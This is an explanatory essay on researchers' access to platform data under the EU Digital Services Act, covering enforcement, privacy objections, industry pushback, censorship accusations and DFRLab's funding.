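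Scott's biography at Tech Policy Press, where he is a contributing editor, lists his DFRLab fellowship alongside one at the Hertie School. He has also continued to work on easier tools. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) introduced a library that lets people use an AI assistant to search the risk assessments and audits that platforms must publish. The library contains the companies' own accounts of their risks, so it cannot replace platform data.

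### How many researchers get data

Platforms have made public-data access difficult in different ways. Scott and Seiling (2025), in *In Critical Condition*, counted 11 required fields on X's application form and 53 questions on Meta's, including one about the applicant's date of birth. They argue that a short form invites incomplete applications. TikTok accepted only researchers in the UK, the US and the European Economic Area. Its terms restricted disclosure of aggregated data, while X's terms barred monitoring "sensitive events", which could describe much of DFRLab's work.

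Seiling coordinates the DSA 40 Data Access Collaboratory, which collects researchers' accounts of applying for data. According to its data, platforms decided most applications within one or two months, but some took over 200 days to reply. Successful applicants often received incomplete or inaccurate data, which researchers discovered by comparing it with data they had scraped themselves.

Vetted access has produced almost nothing so far. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, and AI features were among the main subjects. The Commission wrote that regulators were assessing the applications, although the Irish regulator had rejected at least one in February.

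In mid-September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social-science institute, gave a talk on the DSA at a conference in Hamburg. According to notes on the talk, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns 2026), regulators had still not approved a single application almost eleven months after the portal opened. The notes also describe the platforms' data catalogues as "highly superficial", which makes it harder for researchers to request the right data. Bruns reports that in the Collaboratory's data for Article 40 as a whole, many applications had failed or were still under review, and few had succeeded.

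### Enforcement

The Commission has opened proceedings over access to public data against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok. AliExpress settled in June 2025 by making binding commitments. The case against X has gone furthest, with preliminary findings in July 2024 and a €120 million fine in December 2025, including €40 million for failures on data access. The Commission also found X in breach for limiting how much data researchers could collect and for prohibiting scraping, but not for how long it gave them access.

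In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix these problems. X promised free access, faster decisions and new terms that let eligible researchers scrape public data, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient overall, mainly because of its audit provisions. The Commission clarified several points and approved it anyway. X has until January 2027, two and a half years after the first charge, to carry out the plan, and an audit will follow.

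Meta and TikTok are at an earlier stage. The preliminary findings of October 2025 on data access covered both companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). The Commission suspected that their burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). Meta disputed the findings.

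On 30 November 2026 the Commission accepted binding commitments from Meta on other charges from the same announcement, about how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation. Its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* does not mention researchers, so the data access charge appears to remain open. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), but researchers have so far had to wait years for enforcement to change anything.

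### ChatGPT comes under the law

In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the additional duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Both routes in Article 40 apply to search engines, so researchers will be able to request data about ChatGPT.

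Public-data access will probably be of limited use, because most conversations with ChatGPT are private. Vetted access could matter more. A university team might ask for data on accounts that OpenAI has banned for running influence operations, including their prompts, which outsiders now know only from the company's own reports. The team would have to show that the request was necessary and proportionate for studying a risk in the EU, and nobody can yet say whether a regulator would agree.

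According to Bruns, Weller found the designation odd. Bruns notes that the DSA has no category for large AI services and that ChatGPT qualifies because it includes search. It is therefore uncertain how far the duties extend to conversations without searching. The duties do not cover AI services that the Commission has not designated.

### Scraping, data donation and the UK's plans

Scott and Seiling suggest other ways of getting data if the DSA continues to disappoint. One is public-interest scraping, in which researchers automatically collect public web pages without using the platform's own tools. X, YouTube, Meta and TikTok prohibited it in their terms of service. In its decision on X, the Commission wrote that such a prohibition contradicts Article 40(12), and that eligible researchers need not ask for permission first. X can still detect and block them, and they would then have to prove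 that they qualify. Scraping may be the most useful alternative for DFRLab, because investigators can start as soon as they become suspicious.

Data donation, in which users give researchers a copy of their own platform data, can show what a platform recommended to particular people, which scraping cannot. But the people who run fake accounts are unlikely to donate their data, so the method is better for measuring who saw an operation than for finding it.

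Scott and Seiling also hope EU competition rules will help platforms that are more open to grow. Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, already gives outsiders bulk access to its data. That access does little for research on Facebook or TikTok unless their users move to more open platforms.

The UK plans to combine several of these methods. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives the government power to create a system of researcher access, which Scott and Seiling expected to start in 2027 at the earliest. A publicly funded task force published its recommendations in September 2026 and found that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

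*Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (lead author Boutopoulou, 2026) explains that the measures would take different amounts of time. Regulators could soon publish clearer guidance on scraping for research, and Parliament could later give researchers legal protection. Data donation would become more standardised and eventually continuous, instead of relying on occasional downloads of old data. An independent intermediary would take the longest, because the UK has yet to settle how to govern, fund and build it. It would give researchers data that they cannot scrape or obtain from donors, much as vetted access is supposed to do in the EU.

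## Objections on privacy, business secrets and political independence

People whose posts end up in a research dataset have usually not agreed to take part in a study. Scott concedes that companies "legitimately push back" against outside access over privacy and security, and names the Cambridge Analytica scandal as the best-known example of what can go wrong.

### Privacy after Cambridge Analytica

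In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, offered Facebook users a personality quiz through an app, and those who took it agreed to share data from their profiles. Facebook then also let apps collect data about a user's friends, such as the pages they had liked, so Kogan obtained data on people who had never heard of his quiz. About 270,000 people installed the app, and Facebook later estimated that the app had exposed the data of up to 87 million. Through a company he had set up, Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that wanted to match campaign messages to voters' personalities. Facebook's rules prohibited this, but Facebook no longer controlled the data. When it found out in 2015, it asked for the data to be deleted and accepted assurances that this had been done.

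Much of that data had never been public, so the scandal is more relevant as a warning about vetted access and about data donation, where a donor's file may contain messages from friends who did not donate their data.

Public posts carry a different risk because posts that are harmless on their own can reveal private details when combined. Suppose one of the 3,800 ordinary accounts in the toll example belongs to a teacher. Over three years she mentions which bus she takes, thanks a clinic by name, photographs her street after a storm and complains about the mayor. Few people would scroll back far enough to read all her posts, but a program can collect them within seconds and reveal where she lives, when she is out, how she votes and perhaps what she is being treated for. It can do the same for everyone else in the dataset.

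The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, takes a similar view of bulk collection. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a July draft, warns that scraping happens on a large scale and often without people's knowledge. The draft covers only private organisations that collect training data for AI, but the teacher would be no more likely to know about a researcher's scraping than about an AI company's.

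Scott proposes that a body independent of both governments and platforms decide who gets access. He would also deny governments direct access to the data because, he argues, officials could use it for surveillance, and China or Russia could cite the example to demand the same access from platforms. Researchers who failed to protect people's privacy would face heavy fines under data-protection law.

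These safeguards would have only partly protected against Kogan. He held a post at a respected university, so a vetting body might well have approved him, and a fine would have come after the data had gone. A technical barrier such as Meta's clean room, which API data cannot leave, would have worked better. NetLab UFRJ objects to the clean room because of that restriction.

Researchers can also replace names with codes, which is called pseudonymisation. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft from April, would require anonymised or pseudonymised data wherever it is good enough for the research. The analyst in the toll case could find her cluster this way, since her program needs only links and times. If she keeps the text of the posts, however, anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine and find its author. She must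 also eventually name the 200 accounts so that others can check her finding, though she could leave the other 3,800 coded. But if the cluster turns out to be a genuine campaign group, she will have made a list of 200 political activists.

In other respects the April draft is fairly permissive towards researchers. They can sometimes use sensitive data that people have plainly made public themselves, for example on social media. They may also refuse a request to erase data if erasure would seriously impair the research, which could matter when the people behind an operation want evidence deleted. These allowances apply only to genuine scientific research, which the EDPB would judge by six factors. Anyone who does not meet all six has to justify the claim that their work qualifies, and a think tank's investigators might have to justify more than a university team.

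None of this settles how the DSA's data access rules fit with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The European Data Protection Board's (EDPB) *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September, covers subjects including advertising, recommendation systems and the protection of minors, but has no chapter on Article 40, which contains the data access rules. Respondents to the consultation had pointed out the gap, and the Board says it will address it separately (EDPB, 2026). Businesses and their associations sent 18 of the 33 responses, and academic and research institutions sent four. The final guidelines say that privacy authorities and Digital Services Coordinators should consult each other. Without consultation, a coordinator could approve a project that a privacy authority later found unlawful.

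### What companies want to keep confidential

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, raised objections to vetted access while the Commission was drafting the detailed rules. Its *Feedback on the draft delegated act on data access for researchers* (2024) argues that sharing data with any third party creates risks for platforms' systems and for confidential information about users and businesses. It also warns that hackers could target researchers, or others could intimidate them into handing over data.

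Its most convincing example concerns the methods platforms use to detect bad actors, which vetted researchers might ask to see. If a study revealed that a platform flags any account that posts the same link more than ten times an hour, bad actors would keep their accounts under that limit. The DSA addresses this problem by letting a platform ask the regulator to change a request that would seriously weaken its security or expose trade secrets, but the platform must propose another way to give the researchers adequate data.

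The final delegated act gave the association some of what it wanted.

| CCIA Europe's request | Final delegated act |
|---|---|
| More than five working days for regulators to review an application | Met: regulators have 80 working days and can extend the deadline |
| A say for platforms on the method of access before the regulator decides | Partly met: platforms can suggest conditions, but the regulator need not accept them |
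| Freedom for platforms to set storage and deletion rules in secure environments | Not met, unless the regulator includes such rules in its request |
| No public overview of the data that platforms hold | Not met: platforms should publish catalogues |
| Access only for researchers employed by or enrolled at an organisation in the EU | Not met: researchers need an affiliation, but it can be outside the EU |

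CCIA Europe had called the overview an undue burden and a security risk. The catalogues that Weller's talk described as superficial are very unlikely to have helped an attacker.

The association also wanted platforms to have a larger role in vetting applicants. They would see an applicant's full file, including funding sources and conflicts of interest, and could submit information themselves. Platforms may know things that a regulator does not, such as whether an applicant has misused data before. But they are the subject of the research and have a reason to find fault with their critics. X, which itself vetted applicants for access to public data, accepted very few.

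Another dispute is about what counts as data. The draft gave prices and quantities of goods as examples of what researchers could request, and CCIA Europe wanted examples closer to the DSA's own, such as the number of views a post received. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". She argues that platforms take advantage of this by narrowing the word to aggregated, anonymised datasets they defined in advance. Such datasets would be useless in the toll case, because the analyst would need to know which accounts share a phone and could not learn that from a total of logins by city.

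Supporters of access reply that platforms already share much of this information for money. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says that platforms restrict researchers' access to public data while making money from the same data through advertisers, data brokers and AI training. IDDP's *From Dashboard to Data Acquisition* (2025), a report from a George Washington University institute, examined companies that sell social media monitoring to brands. Its researchers posed as customers in 21 interviews and found that these companies get their data both by scraping and through privileged access that platforms grant to a select few.

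A platform that supplies public posts to a marketing firm cannot easily argue that they are too dangerous to give to a university in bulk. But this does not make the teacher safer, since a second copy of her posts adds to the risk from the first. It also has little bearing on login records or detection methods, which brand-monitoring firms do not sell.

### The charge of censorship

Republicans in the US Congress object to how researchers use their findings. They argue that the government got around the constitutional ban on censoring lawful speech by having researchers ask platforms to remove posts. Their main example is the Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition that tracked false claims about voting in the 2020 election. DFRLab founded it with Stanford University, the University of Washington and the analysis company Graphika. In its announcement, DFRLab (2020) described the coalition's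 purpose as real-time information exchange among researchers, election officials, government agencies, civil society and platforms.

PolitiFact explained in 2022 that the partnership's researchers and selected outside organisations, including government agencies, could flag posts. Analysts investigated these posts and reported some to the platforms. The House Judiciary Committee (2024), in a letter signed by its Republican chairman, Jim Jordan, said the partnership had sent platforms thousands of links with recommendations on how to censor them. According to the letter, the flagged posts included jokes, political opinions and true information. The Washington Examiner's *Stanford researcher minimized DHS role for 2020 election ‘censorship’ group* reports that the partnership examined posts by Donald Trump and Republican senators, among others.

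The investigators' main evidence about DFRLab is an email that Graham Brookie, the lab's director, sent to colleagues on 31 July 2020. "We just set up an election integrity partnership at the request of DHS/CISA," he wrote, as quoted by Fox News, adding that they were in weekly contact. CISA is the US cybersecurity agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The journalist Matt Taibbi (2023) argued that the email disproved the public claim that CISA had not founded the partnership, which he called "government censorship in a ski mask". In a court filing seeking the Atlantic Council's documents, the conservative television channel OAN (2024) accused the Council of censoring its election reporting. OAN was defending itself against a defamation suit by the voting-machine company Smartmatic, so the accusation is a litigant's claim.

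The Election Integrity Partnership replied that it was non-partisan and looked only at false claims about how elections work, not claims about candidates or parties. Brookie answered questions from congressional investigators in 2023. *Ranking Member Thompson Issues Statement Following Repeated Extreme MAGA Republican Slander* (2023), from the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, quotes him as saying CISA had no "formalized or official role" and that he knew of no CISA officials working directly with the partnership. Alex Stamos, who ran Stanford's part, said nobody in government had asked him to set it up and that it received no public funding.

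Committee Democrats chose these excerpts, and none of them deals with Brookie's email. That email is hard to reconcile with Stamos's account. Brookie had no obvious reason to mislead his colleagues, but Stamos was in a better position to know how the partnership began. Even a request from CISA would not show that CISA decided which posts to flag, and Stamos denied that the government had directed the research. CISA was also part of the Trump administration at the time, which makes a government plan against Trump's supporters less plausible.

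The partnership reported in 2021 that the platforms had acted on only about 35% of the links it flagged, most often by adding a label. The complaint about true posts and jokes remains, because a research group that takes tips from government agencies can pass on their mistakes. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a related lawsuit against federal officials because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the officials had acted lawfully.

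Flagging posts is separate from studying them. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers access to data but no say in what a platform removes. Many critics still call the whole DSA a censorship law. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, replied in July 2026 that many of these accusations misrepresent the law. It says the DSA protects free expression from the uncontrolled power of private platforms.

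The US government has acted on the critics' view. In December 2025, weeks after the Commission fined X partly over data access, the State Department imposed visa sanctions on five people, including Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner who had led enforcement of the DSA. The European Conservative's *Who Funds the Defunders?* reports that the department called them agents of a "global censorship-industrial complex". The sanctions could discourage European researchers who need to travel to the United States from using their rights under Article 40 against American companies, although they do not change those rights.

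### Money from governments and from Facebook

DFRLab calls itself a "trusted center of expertise" for democratic governments, industry and civil society. Governments and companies also fund its parent organisation, the Atlantic Council, whose annual donor lists have included the US State Department, the British government, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The lists cover the whole think tank and do not show how much of the money reached the lab. The lab has received grants from the State Department's Global Engagement Center, an office that countered foreign propaganda. Brookie has said those grants paid only for work on other countries.

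In May 2018, two months after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, Facebook announced an election partnership with the Atlantic Council. DFRLab's experts would work with Facebook's security, policy and product teams and update them on new disinformation campaigns. Facebook also gave the lab an undisclosed sum. Brookie told Reuters that August that the donation had made Facebook one of the Council's biggest donors, alongside the British government. That summer Facebook let the lab examine some suspicious pages before removing them. DFRLab thus benefited from the kind of private relationship that Scott later criticised for limiting research to a favoured few.

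The lab's funding creates an obvious conflict of interest, but its record is some evidence that donors do not control what it publishes. It signed the letter against Meta's closure of CrowdTangle, and its Philippine study pointed, with moderate confidence, to possible involvement by the army of a US ally. These few cases cannot rule out subtler donor influence, especially on which subjects the lab does not study.

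### Where the disagreement lies

Supporters of access think safeguards can reduce the privacy risk to an acceptable level. The Knight-Georgetown Institute would start with influential posts and accounts, because a family photo shared with a few followers deserves more protection than a head of state's announcement. It says this lowers the risk without eliminating it. This approach doesn't suit DFRLab's search for hidden accounts, which requires posts from real people for comparison. Rules about how data is handled after collection also won't satisfy people who consider the collection itself harmful.

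The sides also disagree about who should choose the researchers. Platforms have a stake in the results and may favour researchers they already know, as Facebook did in 2018. Regulators are more independent of the companies, but American critics of the DSA see European regulators as censors. Scott's independent body might be more widely trusted, as long as governments and platforms did not choose its members.

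A donor's influence matters less when other people can repeat the work. Anyone with the same posts can rerun a search for accounts that share links in a coordinated way, but they can't test in the same way why a lab chose to study that network or whether "moderate confidence" was the right judgement. Even rerunning the search is difficult while X charges high prices and Meta keeps API data in its clean room. It would be harder still if researchers could publish none of the data from vetted access without the platform's explicit consent, as CCIA Europe has requested. Republicans who distrust DFRLab's findings would need much the same access as the lab to check them.
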